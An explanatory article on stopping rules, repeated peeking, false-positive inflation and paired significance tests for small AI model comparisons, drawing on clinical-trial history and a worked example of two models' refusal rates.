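# Stopping rules and repeated peeking when comparing AI models on small evaluations

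## What a small comparison of two AI systems involves

A stopping rule determines when an experiment stops collecting data. In AI evaluation, the experiment is often a comparison in which an evaluator gives two versions of a system the same test questions, scores the answers and checks whether one version does better. The test sets can be small, with a few hundred questions or fewer, and the scores come in during the run. An evaluator who watches the scores may stop when the gap looks convincing, run more questions when it doesn't, or adjust the system and try again. Each of these choices makes it easier to mistake luck for improvement. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the Second World War, first for weapons testing and later for clinical trials, and AI evaluators have recently begun to borrow their methods.

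In an invented example, a developer wants to replace model A with model B, which it has trained to refuse harmful requests more reliably. An evaluator sends both models the same 120 harmful requests, once each and in random order. A model passes an item if it refuses and fails if it complies. The evaluator checks the tally after 40, 80 and 120 requests.

| Requests completed | Only A fails | Only B fails | A's failure rate minus B's |
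|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 1 | 12.5 points |
| 80 | 11 | 2 | 11.3 points |
| 120 | 14 | 5 | 7.5 points |

By the end there are also 8 requests that both models fail and 93 that both pass. The other 19 are *discordant pairs*, which one model passes and the other fails, and the difference between the models comes entirely from them. In total, A has failed 22 of 120 requests (18.3%) and B has failed 13 (10.8%). The discordant pairs in the last 40 requests split evenly, three against each model, so the gap in failure rates shrank. Someone who stopped after 80 requests would have reported a bigger improvement.

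### Conditions, items and repeated runs

A and B are the two *conditions*, the versions of the system being compared. They may differ in the model, the checkpoint (a saved state from partway through training), the prompt or the strictness of a safeguard setting. For agents, which act through tools over many steps, the condition also includes the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a statistical model to 29,923 results from 54 models and 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks, and allows for scaffolds that suit particular models on particular benchmarks. Such a match can change the ranking even if the models' average performance stays the same. An evaluator who changes the model and scaffold together cannot attribute the difference in results to the model.

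Each test question, prompt or task is an *item*. Because A and B are tested on the same items, the evaluator can compare their results item by item. This *paired comparison* usually gives a more precise answer than comparing two separate averages.

A language model may answer the same item differently on different runs, so evaluators often run each item several times. This helps less than it seems to. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, splits the uncertainty in a score into two parts. With n items and K runs of each:

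variance of the average score = (variance between items + variance within items ÷ K) ÷ n

More runs reduce only the within-item part of the variance, which comes from variation in a model's answers to the same question. The between-item part comes from which questions were chosen for the test, and only more questions reduce it. Ten runs of 120 requests produce 1,200 answers, but still cover only 120 items. Miller works through a case in which answers are either right or wrong and difficulty ranges evenly from impossible to trivial. Going from one run per item to two cuts the variance by a third, four runs halve it, and no number of runs removes more than two thirds.

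The balance between the two parts differs from task to task. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of two tasks, one about small tables of penguins and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on both. Compared with the logic task, the models answered each penguin question more consistently from run to run, but their performance varied more between questions. Extra runs would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the logic task, and extra questions would reduce it more on the penguin task.

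### These items, or items like them

The 120 requests can be treated as the only ones of interest or as a sample from a wider class. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the study behind NIST's report, calls performance on the fixed set *benchmark accuracy* and performance on all similar potential items *generalized accuracy*. To compare A and B on benchmark accuracy, the evaluator has to account only for how much the answers would vary on another run. If both models always answered a given request the same way, the 7.5-point gap would be the exact difference on those 120 requests, and no statistical test would be needed. To compare them on generalized accuracy, the evaluator also has to account for chance in which requests were included. The margins of error are therefore wider, and according to NIST, two models can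 differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

A safety claim nearly always needs the broad reading, since people who want to misuse a model will not limit themselves to the evaluator's list. The broad reading assumes that the items represent a larger class of requests. Miller treats them as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of questions, but people usually write the requests or collect them from wherever they can. Better statistics also cannot settle how wide the class is. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that inferring progress on image classification in general from good scores on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, goes beyond statistical estimation and needs a separate case for the test's validity. Similarly, if all 120 requests are in English, no p-value can justify extending the result to requests in Hindi.

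Sometimes an evaluator runs only part of a fixed benchmark to draw conclusions about the whole. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026), for example, compares larger and smaller versions of older language models on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. It uses the first 161 items in each of ten groups to draw conclusions about whole groups of up to 2,627 items. The items must be in random order for this to be legitimate, because an evaluator whose easy items come first will learn only about the easy items. Evaluators can forget to shuffle, and Pilditch (2026) recommends it in *Knowing When to Stop*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, noting that the evaluation framework Inspect does not shuffle by default.

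### Chance, false positives and power

The evaluator usually starts with a *null hypothesis*, here that A and B fail equally often on harmful requests of this kind. A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed if that hypothesis and every other assumption of the test were true. The evaluator sets a cut-off in advance, conventionally 0.05, and declares a difference if the p-value is at or below it.

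The calculation of a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) puts this mistake first in a list of 25 common misinterpretations. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found this and related mistakes even among people with advanced statistical training.

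Two long-run rates describe how good a testing procedure is. The *false-positive rate*, or type I error rate, is how often the procedure declares a difference when there is none. *Power* is the probability that it detects a real difference of a stated size. The size has to be stated because power depends on it. A test with 120 requests would almost certainly detect a fall in failures from 40% to 5%, but would usually miss a fall from 6% to 4%. Greenland and colleagues warn that in a small study even large effects may be "drowned in noise", so failing to detect a difference in a small test does not show that the models are equal.

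Both rates depend on the whole procedure, including the stopping rule. Suppose one evaluator runs all 120 requests and tests once, while another tests as the results come in and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. The second evaluator has a higher false-positive rate, even though the two would sometimes end up with identical data. An ordinary p-value assumes the first procedure or an equivalent one.

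### Adding data and changing the system

Evaluators repeat their tests in two ways, and the remedies are different.

Going from 40 requests to 80 gives the evaluator more evidence about A and B without changing either system. Each analysis along the way is a *look*. *Peeking* means using ordinary test results at these looks to decide whether to continue. In the IBM Research paper *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) warn that peeking invalidates the standard reading of p-values. Peeking includes both stopping early and continuing after a disappointing result. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) describe the latter in robotics in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* A researcher compares two control programs over a set number of trials, finds no clear winner, and is tempted to add a few more trials and run the same test again. Doing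 this with an ordinary test invalidates its statistical guarantee.

Changing the system raises different problems. Suppose that after all 120 requests the developer reads the 13 that B complied with, rewrites B's instructions to cover them, and runs the new version on the same 120. This run adds no evidence about B, because the new version is a new condition, and the developer has fitted it to the requests used to test it. A low failure count may reflect that fitting more than any improvement on unseen requests. And if the developer tries twenty versions and keeps the best, its score will probably be partly due to luck. A stopping rule that keeps the comparison of A with B valid does not prevent these problems.

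AI evaluation makes it easy to peek repeatedly and to decide when to stop based on the results, because they arrive one by one and someone is usually watching. Snyder and colleagues report that robotics researchers can often run only 10 to 60 trials per setting, partly because a person has to reset the scene after each one. Anyone who does this dozens of times will notice which system is ahead. Language models are much easier to rerun, and training pipelines often produce hundreds or thousands of candidate models to evaluate, according to Arviv and colleagues.

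Hard items are scarce. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, has 198 of them, and HumanEval, a programming test, has 164. Cost also limits the supply, since Pilditch notes that a single task in some agent benchmarks can use hundreds of dollars' worth of computation. Developers therefore reuse the same items for each new version. Repeated runs don't change a test item, whereas most patients would be affected by having already gone through a clinical trial, but the developer gets to know the item well over those runs.

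One good reason to check results early is that it can save runs. Pilditch built a tool that monitors an evaluation and stops it once the estimates are precise or stable enough. In nine trial settings of about 200 items, with ten runs planned for each item, it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs and left the overall conclusions equivalent. But the tool estimates one system's score, which is easier than telling two similar systems apart. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, warns that models with similar performance may need almost the full benchmark.

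### From ordnance tests to clinical trials

The mathematics of stopping rules grew out of the wish to end tests early. During the Second World War, a US Navy captain complained to W. Allen Wallis, director of the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, that ordnance trials used thousands of rounds when a seasoned officer could often see the answer after a few hundred. The captain wanted a mechanical rule for when to stop. According to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, inspectors were already cutting tests short on their own judgement, and the Navy wanted to know whether this was justified.

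Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman made some progress and then handed the problem to a stronger mathematician, Abraham Wald. Wald was unenthusiastic, according to Wallis's recollection, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020). He phoned the next day to concede that the idea made sense, though he expected such tests to be less powerful than existing ones. The day after that, he phoned again to say that they were more powerful and that he could explain how to build them. His method, which he published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), compares two hypotheses after every observation and stops once the data favour one strongly enough. Thousands of wartime production facilities used sequential analysis, according to the American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald*.

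Peter Armitage brought the idea to medicine. During the war he had worked on sampling inspection for the British Ministry of Supply, where an inspector might test 30 fuses from a batch and take a further sample only if the result was unclear. In *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*, Armitage (2013) describes the simplest medical version, in which investigators pair patients, randomly assign the two treatments within each pair, and record a "preference" for whichever treatment does better. These preferences have the same form as the discordant pairs of A and B. In medicine, the reason for stopping early was to spare patients the worse treatment rather than to save money.

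Wald's test never caught on in clinical trials. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests this may be because the test can run indefinitely when the truth lies between its two hypotheses. The trials that Armitage advised on in the 1950s limited how long they could run. As trials spread across many hospitals, monitoring committees began to review the data at intervals, and analyzing the data after every patient no longer suited the way trials were run. Stuart Pocock in 1977, and Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming in 1979, developed *group-sequential designs*, which permit a limited number of looks at the data and set a stricter threshold at each. *Interim analyses and stopping rules in cancer clinical trials* describes these as the first sequential methods that trials used extensively. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets made the timing of looks flexible with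 *alpha spending*, which divides the permitted false-positive rate among the looks as data accumulate.

Interim analysis spread faster than formal rules for when to stop. Armitage recalls a 1978 survey of cancer researchers in which most trials used some interim analysis but few had a formal stopping rule. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) reports that regulators in the United States and Europe endorsed group-sequential designs with alpha spending only in 1998. The US Food and Drug Administration was still consulting on international guidance for trials that adapt as they go when it issued *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* as a draft in 2025. AI researchers began borrowing these methods only recently. Arviv and colleagues apply Pocock's approach to model benchmarks, and other researchers use *anytime-valid*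 methods, which keep their error guarantee whenever the evaluator stops and so allow a check after every result.

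## How repeated peeking creates false positives

The evaluator comparing models A and B could run an ordinary significance test at each of the three looks, using only the discordant pairs. If the models are equally safe, each discordant pair is as likely to go against A as against B, like a fair coin toss. After 40 requests, the split was 6–1 against A. Of the 128 possible outcomes of seven coin tosses, 16 are at least that uneven in either direction, so p = 0.125. The same calculation gives the other two p-values.

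| Requests completed | Discordant pairs (only A fails – only B fails) | Exact two-sided p-value | Gap in failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6–1 | 0.125 | 12.5 points |
| 80 | 11–2 | 0.022 | 11.25 points |
| 120 | 14–5 | 0.064 | 7.5 points |

An evaluator who stopped at 80 would report a significant improvement of 11.25 points, while one who had planned to run 120 would report a gap of 7.5 points that was not significant. B may well be the safer model in either case, but stopping at the first significant result produces more false positives.

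### The difference as a random walk

A counter starts at zero, goes up by one whenever only A fails, goes down by one whenever only B fails, and stays the same when the models agree. If A and B are equally safe, the counter follows a *random walk*, in which each step is equally likely to go up or down. After n discordant pairs, its typical distance from zero is about √n, so about 4 after 16 pairs and 10 after 100. A 5% test amounts to setting boundaries at 1.96√n above and below zero, about twice the typical distance, and declaring a difference if the counter lies outside them.

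At any one moment chosen in advance, about 5% of such walks are outside, but not always the same ones, since some stray early and come back while others stray late. An evaluator who tests once, at the end, declares a difference only for the walks that are outside at the end. An evaluator who stops at the first significant look also declares a difference for walks that were outside earlier and would have come back. Stopping keeps the evaluator from collecting the later data that would have corrected those errors.

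Suppose an evaluator tests two equally good models at the 5% level after 50 discordant pairs, and again after 100 if the first result isn't significant. The first test gives a false positive in 5% of such comparisons. If the second test used entirely new data, it would give a false positive in 5% of the remaining 95%, for a total of 9.75%. But half of its data comes from the first test, so the two test statistics have a correlation of √(50/100), or about 0.71. Many of the comparisons that would be significant at 100 pairs were already significant at 50. The 50 new pairs still add some false positives, but fewer than entirely new data would, and the total is about 8%.

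The risk of a false positive in the example of A and B can be calculated exactly. The looks came after 7, 13 and 19 discordant pairs. To get p below 0.05, the evaluator would need a split of 7–0 at the first look, at least 11–2 at the second or at least 15–4 at the third. Two equally safe models would produce such splits 1.6%, 2.2% and 1.9% of the time. Because some runs qualify at more than one look, the chance of at least one false positive is 4.2%, less than the 5.7% sum. Testing at all three looks therefore more than doubles the 1.9% risk of a single test at the end. The total stays under 5% only because an exact test on so few pairs is stricter than its nominal level, and testing more often quickly uses up that margin.

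### How fast the risk grows

Statisticians already knew that repeated testing raised the false-positive rate, but they had argued about it with few numbers. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated the size of the increase. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives a table for equally spaced looks at a normally distributed outcome, and its entries match the 1969 results where the two overlap. The last column below shows what the rate would be if every test used entirely new data.

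| Tests at the 5% level | Overall false-positive rate | Rate with entirely new data each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 3 | 11% | 14% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | almost 100% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

People sometimes misquote these figures. For example, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the main guideline for reporting clinical trials, gives the false positive rate for five analyses as about 19%, but that is the rate for ten.

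The first few looks raise the false positive rate the most. After that, each tenfold increase in the number of looks adds between 14 and 18 percentage points. The hundredth look shares 99% of its data with the ninety-ninth, so it adds very little chance of a new false positive. The risk added by each look depends on how much the data have grown, in proportion, since the last one.

This also explains why unlimited looks make a false positive certain. Suppose an evaluator looks only after 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 discordant pairs, and so on, multiplying by 100 each time. Each look is based on 99% new data, so it adds a nearly independent 5% chance of a false positive. With enough looks, one will give a false positive. The law of the iterated logarithm is a more exact result, by which the largest swings of a random walk eventually exceed any fixed multiple of √n. A stricter fixed threshold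 therefore only delays the error. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) mentions a scientist who stops at 0.04 rather than 0.05 to look less suspicious, and who would still be "predestined to make a type-I error" if the data never ran out.

Benchmarks have a limited number of items, and pass/fail results give slightly lower false-positive rates than those in Pocock's table. Ludbrook, in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, quotes the 1969 figures for pairs that each favour one side or the other, with a test after every pair. The false-positive rate is 5.5% by 10 pairs, 10.7% by 20, 17.1% by 50 and 22.7% by 100. It starts low because none of the first five tests can reach p < 0.05, since even a 5–0 split gives p = 0.0625. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) roughly reproduced these figures with 10,000 simulated runs per setting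 and got about 26% by 150 pairs.

For an AI evaluation, the pairs to count are the discordant ones. The comparison of A and B had 19 discordant pairs among 120 requests, so an evaluator who tested after every request would have a false-positive rate of around 10%, far below the table's 37% for 100 looks. The rate would be much closer to 37% if the two models disagreed on most items.

### Why stopping early exaggerates the effect

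Peeking also distorts the reported size of a difference, even a real one. With 13 discordant pairs among 80 requests, the most even split that reaches significance is 11–2, a gap of 11.25 percentage points. With 7 discordant pairs among 40 requests, only a 7–0 split is significant, a gap of 17.5 points. In either case, an evaluator who stops early because the result is significant will report an improvement of at least 11.25 points, however small the true improvement is.

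Suppose B really is safer, and A alone fails in three out of four discordant pairs. If the looks again come after 7, 13 and 19 discordant pairs, the true gap is about 8 points. The evaluator would stop at 40 or 80 requests in a little over a third of such comparisons, and the gap reported in those would average 14 points. The comparisons that went on to 120 would average about 6.5 points. Most early stops are runs in which chance exaggerated the real gap, and they end before more data can correct the estimate. *SNOOP* (2006), which presents a program for demonstrating the dangers of premature testing, describes the same inflation of effect sizes.

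Early estimates can swing widely in real studies too. Pocock describes a trial of two drug combinations for advanced lymphoma. After 25 patients, the tumour response rate was 24 percentage points higher on one combination than on the other. The gap was 2 points after 76 patients and 18 points after 126. At that last look, the fifth, an ordinary test gave a p-value below 0.05. Pocock still called the result "interesting but inconclusive", because five looks require a stricter threshold. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* also cites the instability of early test statistics as a reason not to stop just because p has fallen below 0.05.

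So a developer who replaces A with B based on an early stop will probably see a smaller improvement in use than in the evaluation. Running the remaining 40 requests would improve the estimate, but it would not make the test at 80 requests valid.

### Peeking by psychologists and web companies

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) wanted to show fellow psychologists how much ordinary flexibility in research matters. They cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to using interim results to decide when to stop collecting data, and they report that many colleagues thought the practice nearly harmless. So they simulated it, drawing two groups from the same distribution.

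If a researcher collects 20 observations per group, tests, and then adds 10 more per group and retests when the result is not significant, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 7.7%. If the researcher instead starts with 10 per group, tests after every further observation per group, and stops at a significant result or at 50 per group, the rate is 22.1%. Testing only after every 20 further observations reduces it to 12.7%. Starting with 20 per group, but still testing after every addition, reduces it from 22.1% to 16.3%.

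Peeking produces even more false positives when combined with other kinds of flexibility. When the simulated researcher who added data once could also choose between two correlated outcome measures or their average, the false positive rate rose to 14.4%. An AI evaluator has a similar choice when two automated graders score the same answers.

Web companies face the same problem on a larger scale when they run A/B tests, which show different versions of a page to different visitors. Dashboards update the results continuously. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) shows the dashboard of a test in which both versions were identical. The "chance to beat baseline" still rose above 95% at one point, and a user watching the dashboard could have stopped the test then and declared a winner.

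They also simulated a stopping rule that seems more careful. The user waits for p to fall below 0.05, enters the observed effect into a sample-size calculator, and stops only if the test already has the required number of observations. After 10,000 observations, the false-positive rate was still more than double its nominal level. The extra check fails because it uses the same estimate, inflated by chance, as the test. It is equivalent to using a somewhat stricter fixed threshold.

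Real experimenters with money at stake also appear to stop tests when the results reach significance. In *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing*, Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018) examined daily results from 2,101 commercial experiments run in 2014 on the testing platform Optimizely. They looked for a jump in the chance of stopping when an experiment crossed a significance threshold. They estimate that about 57% of experimenters stopped because their result had reached 90% confidence.

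Among those experimenters, peeking raised the share of declared effects that were not real from 33% to 42%. This share, the *false discovery rate*, differs from the false-positive rate because it also depends on how many of the tested ideas work. About 70% of the ideas tested here had no effect. We cannot tell from the data what the experimenters were thinking, but the daily records are stronger evidence than a survey of what people admit to. If most of the changes AI developers made to a model had no effect on its safety, many of the safety improvements they announced would also be false, even at a modest false-positive rate.

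### Informal peeking

Few people who peek think of themselves as running repeated significance tests. Ludbrook criticizes laboratory researchers who, like the roboticist tempted to add trials, do "a few more experiments" after each near miss. An evaluator who sees p = 0.064 after 120 requests will be tempted to write 40 more. This can only help the claim of a difference, because nobody adds items to recheck a result of p = 0.04.

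Suppose a researcher has planned a sample size, gets a p-value slightly above 0.05, and uses the data to calculate a larger sample. Testing again still raises the chance of a false positive, however well the new sample size is calculated. The first test already had a 5% chance of a false positive, and the final test adds to it, much as in the simulated top-up that gave 7.7%. Ludbrook is more lenient in this case, and too generous. He calls it "not unreasonable" to continue and reports the argument that the final test then needs no adjustment.

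Some evaluators rerun a disappointing batch and discard the original. If they use new items, a false positive is more likely than if they had added those items to the old ones, because the attempts share no data. Five separate attempts have a 23% chance of at least one false positive (last column of the table), compared with 14% for five looks at accumulating data. Rerunning the same items leaves less to chance, since only the models' answers can vary. A crashed server or a broken grader is a legitimate reason to rerun, but the evaluator has to apply such reasons equally to good and bad results, and people search harder for a bug when the numbers disappoint them.

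The problem persists when an AI system does the analysis. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), eleven language models analyzed simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. Each model had ten rounds to improve its method of statistical adjustment, and saw the estimate and p-value after every attempt. The false-positive rate was between 9.6% and 12.5%, depending on the model, when the models searched on the complete data, and between 5.4% and 7.9% when they had to fix their method for each round before seeing that round's batch of data. The models were changing the analysis rather than the amount of data, but the mechanism is similar, because making choices after seeing the results made false positives more likely.

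Stopping as soon as a test shows no significant harm is especially troublesome for AI safety. Suppose an evaluator wants to check that B is no more dangerous than A, tests after each small batch, and approves B the first time the difference is not significant. This will nearly always happen at the first look. Even if B alone fails all of the first five discordant pairs, p is 0.0625, so the evaluator could still approve B.

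Waiting until B is ahead isn't much better, though it sounds more demanding. Suppose that B is more dangerous, and that B alone fails in three out of five discordant pairs. B will still be ahead after the first discordant pair 40% of the time. With unlimited items, the evaluator will eventually stop in two runs out of three, because a random walk that drifts against B often still puts B ahead briefly.

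The usual 5% limit gives no protection when an evaluator wants to conclude that B is safe. It limits how often the evaluator declares a difference that does not exist, but the dangerous mistake in this case is to miss a real difference, and stopping early makes that more likely. Clinical trials also check early for harm, but their monitoring committees stop when harm appears, so if chance misleads them, they usually abandon a harmless treatment. An evaluator who stops when no harm appears can be misled into putting a harmful model into use.

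### When a look does no damage

Looking at interim results does not by itself create false positives, because A's and B's answers to the remaining requests do not depend on whether anyone has read the tally. Johari and colleagues note that a user who waits for the sample size she chose in advance, and only then compares the p-value with her threshold, gets the intended error rate. Watching the dashboard in the meantime does not change that rate. A look is harmless if nothing it could have shown would have changed when the run stopped, which results counted, how the evaluator analyzed them or whether anyone reported them.

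An exact test at the 5% level cannot reach significance before the sixth discordant pair, so testing earlier adds no false positives if the evaluator would stop only for significance. Checks for technical faults can also be harmless. *Peeking at A/B tests* (2017), a blog post that summarizes a later paper by Johari and colleagues, recommends monitoring a running test in order to stop it quickly if it is buggy or doing harm, provided that nobody uses those looks to judge whether the new version works. Counting error messages for A and B together would meet that condition.

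Peeking cannot raise the false-positive rate if the evaluator uses it only to decide whether to give up early. Suppose the evaluator may stop at 40 requests because B seems unlikely to beat A, but may declare B better only at 120. The early look then slightly lowers both the false-positive rate and the statistical power. This holds only if an evaluator who gives up reports that the evaluation found no improvement. Presenting the abandoned run as evidence that the two models are equally safe makes it another case of stopping when no harm shows.

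The harder cases depend on what the evaluator would have done with different data. In the comparison of A and B, the look at 40 requests gave p = 0.125, and the run continued. If the evaluator would have stopped at a split of 7–0, that look contributes to the 4.2% even though the run continued. Many Bayesian statisticians object to judging evidence by results that never occurred, but calculating how often a method errs requires counting those other possible runs.

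An evaluator's memory is weak evidence of whether a look at the results could have stopped the run. Someone who saw p = 0.022 at 80 requests and continued may sincerely believe that no result would have made them stop, though p = 0.001 might have. Knowing the score can also affect later work, such as how strictly a person grades a borderline refusal. Pocock worried about how doctors would react to interim results and advised keeping some of those results secret. The claim that a look made no difference is much more credible if the evaluator had fixed the number of items in writing beforehand, or if the people who could stop the run had not seen the tally.

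## Choosing a test for paired results on few items

The p-values given so far for A and B came from an exact test on the discordant pairs. Other standard tests give different p-values for the same 120 requests, some below 0.05 and some above it. An evaluator therefore has to choose a test as well as a stopping rule, and on a small evaluation the choice of test can determine whether the difference counts as significant.

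### Why pairing makes the comparison sharper

Some requests are harder to refuse than others. A and B both failed 8 of the 120. If their failures had nothing to do with each other, they would be expected to share only two or three (22 × 13 ÷ 120 = 2.4). A test set that happens to contain many hard requests raises both failure rates, and much of that rise cancels when the evaluator subtracts one rate from the other:

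variance of the gap = variance of A's rate + variance of B's rate − 2 × their covariance

The covariance measures how much the two rates rise and fall together. Comparing 22 out of 120 with 13 out of 120 as if the models had faced separate sets of requests leaves out the covariance term, which raises the standard error of the 7.5-point gap from 3.6 points to 4.5. A paired analysis would reach the same precision with about 74 requests instead of 120.

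When the two models' scores vary equally, pairing multiplies the variance of the estimated difference by 1 minus their correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller reports a reduction of only a third in this case, but his formula gives a half.) Real models' scores are often correlated enough for pairing to greatly reduce the number of items needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that, in the median case, an unpaired analysis would have needed 2.15 times as many items.

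Pairing removes only what the models share. Each model's own run-to-run randomness remains, and so do differences in which requests each one finds hard.

### McNemar's test and its variants

A's true failure rate is the probability that only A fails plus the probability that both fail. B's is the probability that only B fails plus the same probability that both fail. The two rates are therefore equal exactly when "only A fails" and "only B fails" are equally likely, so a test of whether the models are equally safe can treat the discordant pairs as fair coin tosses and ignore the other 101 requests. This is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

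With 19 tosses, the expected number against A is 9.5, with a standard deviation of √19 ÷ 2, or about 2.2. The observed 14 is 2.06 standard deviations above that, which equals (14 − 5) ÷ √19. The normal curve then gives p = 0.039. Software often reports the square of 2.06 as a chi-squared statistic, with the same p-value. The exact version of the test uses the coin-toss probabilities instead of the normal curve and gives p = 0.064.

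| Test | p-value for A and B |
|---|---|
| McNemar, normal approximation | 0.039 |
| McNemar, mid-p | 0.041 |
| McNemar, exact | 0.064 |
| McNemar, normal approximation with continuity correction | 0.066 |
| Unpaired comparison of 22/120 with 13/120 | 0.10 |

The *continuity correction* subtracts 1 from the difference of 9 because counts are whole numbers. The *mid-p* version counts only half the probability of the observed split, which here reduces the exact p-value of 0.064 by 0.022.

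The mid-p test is an alternative to the exact test, which is stricter than its nominal 5% level. With 19 discordant pairs, the exact test has a false-positive rate of only 1.9%, so it misses more real differences. The mid-p test accepts a 14–5 split as significant, which makes its false-positive rate 6.4% when there are exactly 19 discordant pairs. But the number of discordant pairs varies by chance, and for other numbers the mid-p test's rate is often well below 5%.

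In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated false-positive rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size (10 to 100 items), success rate and strength of association. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The exact test averaged 2.0%, and the continuity-corrected test was slightly stricter. The plain normal approximation averaged 4.3% and exceeded 5% in 29% of the combinations, though it never exceeded 5.4%. It exceeded 5% mainly in the larger samples, although textbooks recommend the exact test for small samples on the grounds that the approximation is unsafe there.

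Fagerland and colleagues recommend never reporting the exact or continuity-corrected versions. That advice is slightly too strong. The exact test is guaranteed to keep its false-positive rate within the chosen limit, while the mid-p test did so in every case they tried but has no such guarantee. An evaluator who would much rather miss an improvement than announce a false one could reasonably choose the exact test and use more items to compensate. For most comparisons, mid-p is the better default.

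### Fixing the test before seeing the data

In published comparisons too, the normal approximation and the exact test can fall on opposite sides of 0.05. Fagerland and colleagues cite a study of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant, in which the discordant pairs split 7–1. The normal approximation gives p = 0.034 and the exact test gives 0.070. This can also happen with large samples, because people use them to try to detect smaller gaps. Kotawala found a gap of 0.46 points between two language models on the 10,042 items of HellaSwag, with p = 0.049 by the normal approximation and 0.054 by the exact test.

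AI researchers have no standard test for paired results on few items. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) uses the chi-squared approximation, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the continuity correction, and *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) uses the exact test. Each choice is defensible, but the improvement in the comparison of A and B would be significant only under the uncorrected chi-squared approximation.

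Choosing among the four versions of McNemar's test after seeing the results does little harm. Near the 5% threshold, the normal approximation always gives the smallest of the four p-values, so picking the smallest amounts to using that approximation every time. Its false-positive rate is 5.4% at worst in Fagerland's calculations. But few people who look for a favorable result only switch between these tests. They can also drop items that look faulty, change the grader or use a different kind of interval, and together these choices can raise the false-positive rate far more.

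Choosing a test after seeing the results is more dangerous when the evaluator hopes to find no difference. If B had been the one to fail 14 requests alone, a developer who wanted to release B could report the exact test, or the unpaired test with its p-value of 0.10, and write that the models did not differ significantly. Limiting false positives does not prevent this. Evaluators should therefore write down one test and one rule for excluding items before anyone sees a result.

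### Intervals that hold up on small samples

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true difference. A method for making 95% intervals should produce intervals that contain the true difference in 95% of repetitions, and the percentage that actually do is the method's *coverage*.

The usual interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results roughly follow a normal curve, and it estimates the standard error from the same items. Both the normal curve and the estimated standard error can be unreliable when there are few items. If a model refuses all 30 requests in a test, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval for its compliance rate runs from 0% to 0%, as if it were certain that the model never complies. The Wilson interval (1927) calculates the standard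 error separately for each candidate value of the true rate, and for the same result it runs from 0% to 11%.

Many evaluators use the *bootstrap* instead. They randomly resample their own results, with replacement, thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the resulting scores. This method doesn't assume that scores follow a normal curve, but it can't produce outcomes missing from the original sample, so if a model refused all thirty items, every resample will also contain thirty refusals.

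Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested these intervals on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). Even with 100 items, the 95% interval from the normal approximation captured the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap interval also fell short of 95%. Wilson intervals did well, as did a simple Bayesian interval that treats every success rate as equally likely beforehand, updates on the results and takes the middle 95% of the updated distribution.

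Bowyer and colleagues then simulated pairs of models with correlated answers. On small samples, intervals from the normal approximation and the bootstrap again contained the true value less often than their stated confidence level. They recommended a Bayesian interval that models the correlation.

Arawjo (2026) tested more methods and recommended a different one for pairs in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. His simulations varied the success rate, the correlation and the true difference, and included some deliberately lopsided cases. He ran 300 simulated evaluations for each setting and sample size.

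| 95% interval for a paired pass/fail difference | Average coverage | With 15 items | With 100 items | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 78.1% | 62.9% | 88.6% | 1.0% |
| Bayesian paired | 97.4% | 98.6% | 95.7% | 89.0% |
| Bonett–Price | 97.9% | 99.2% | 96.7% | 91.7% |

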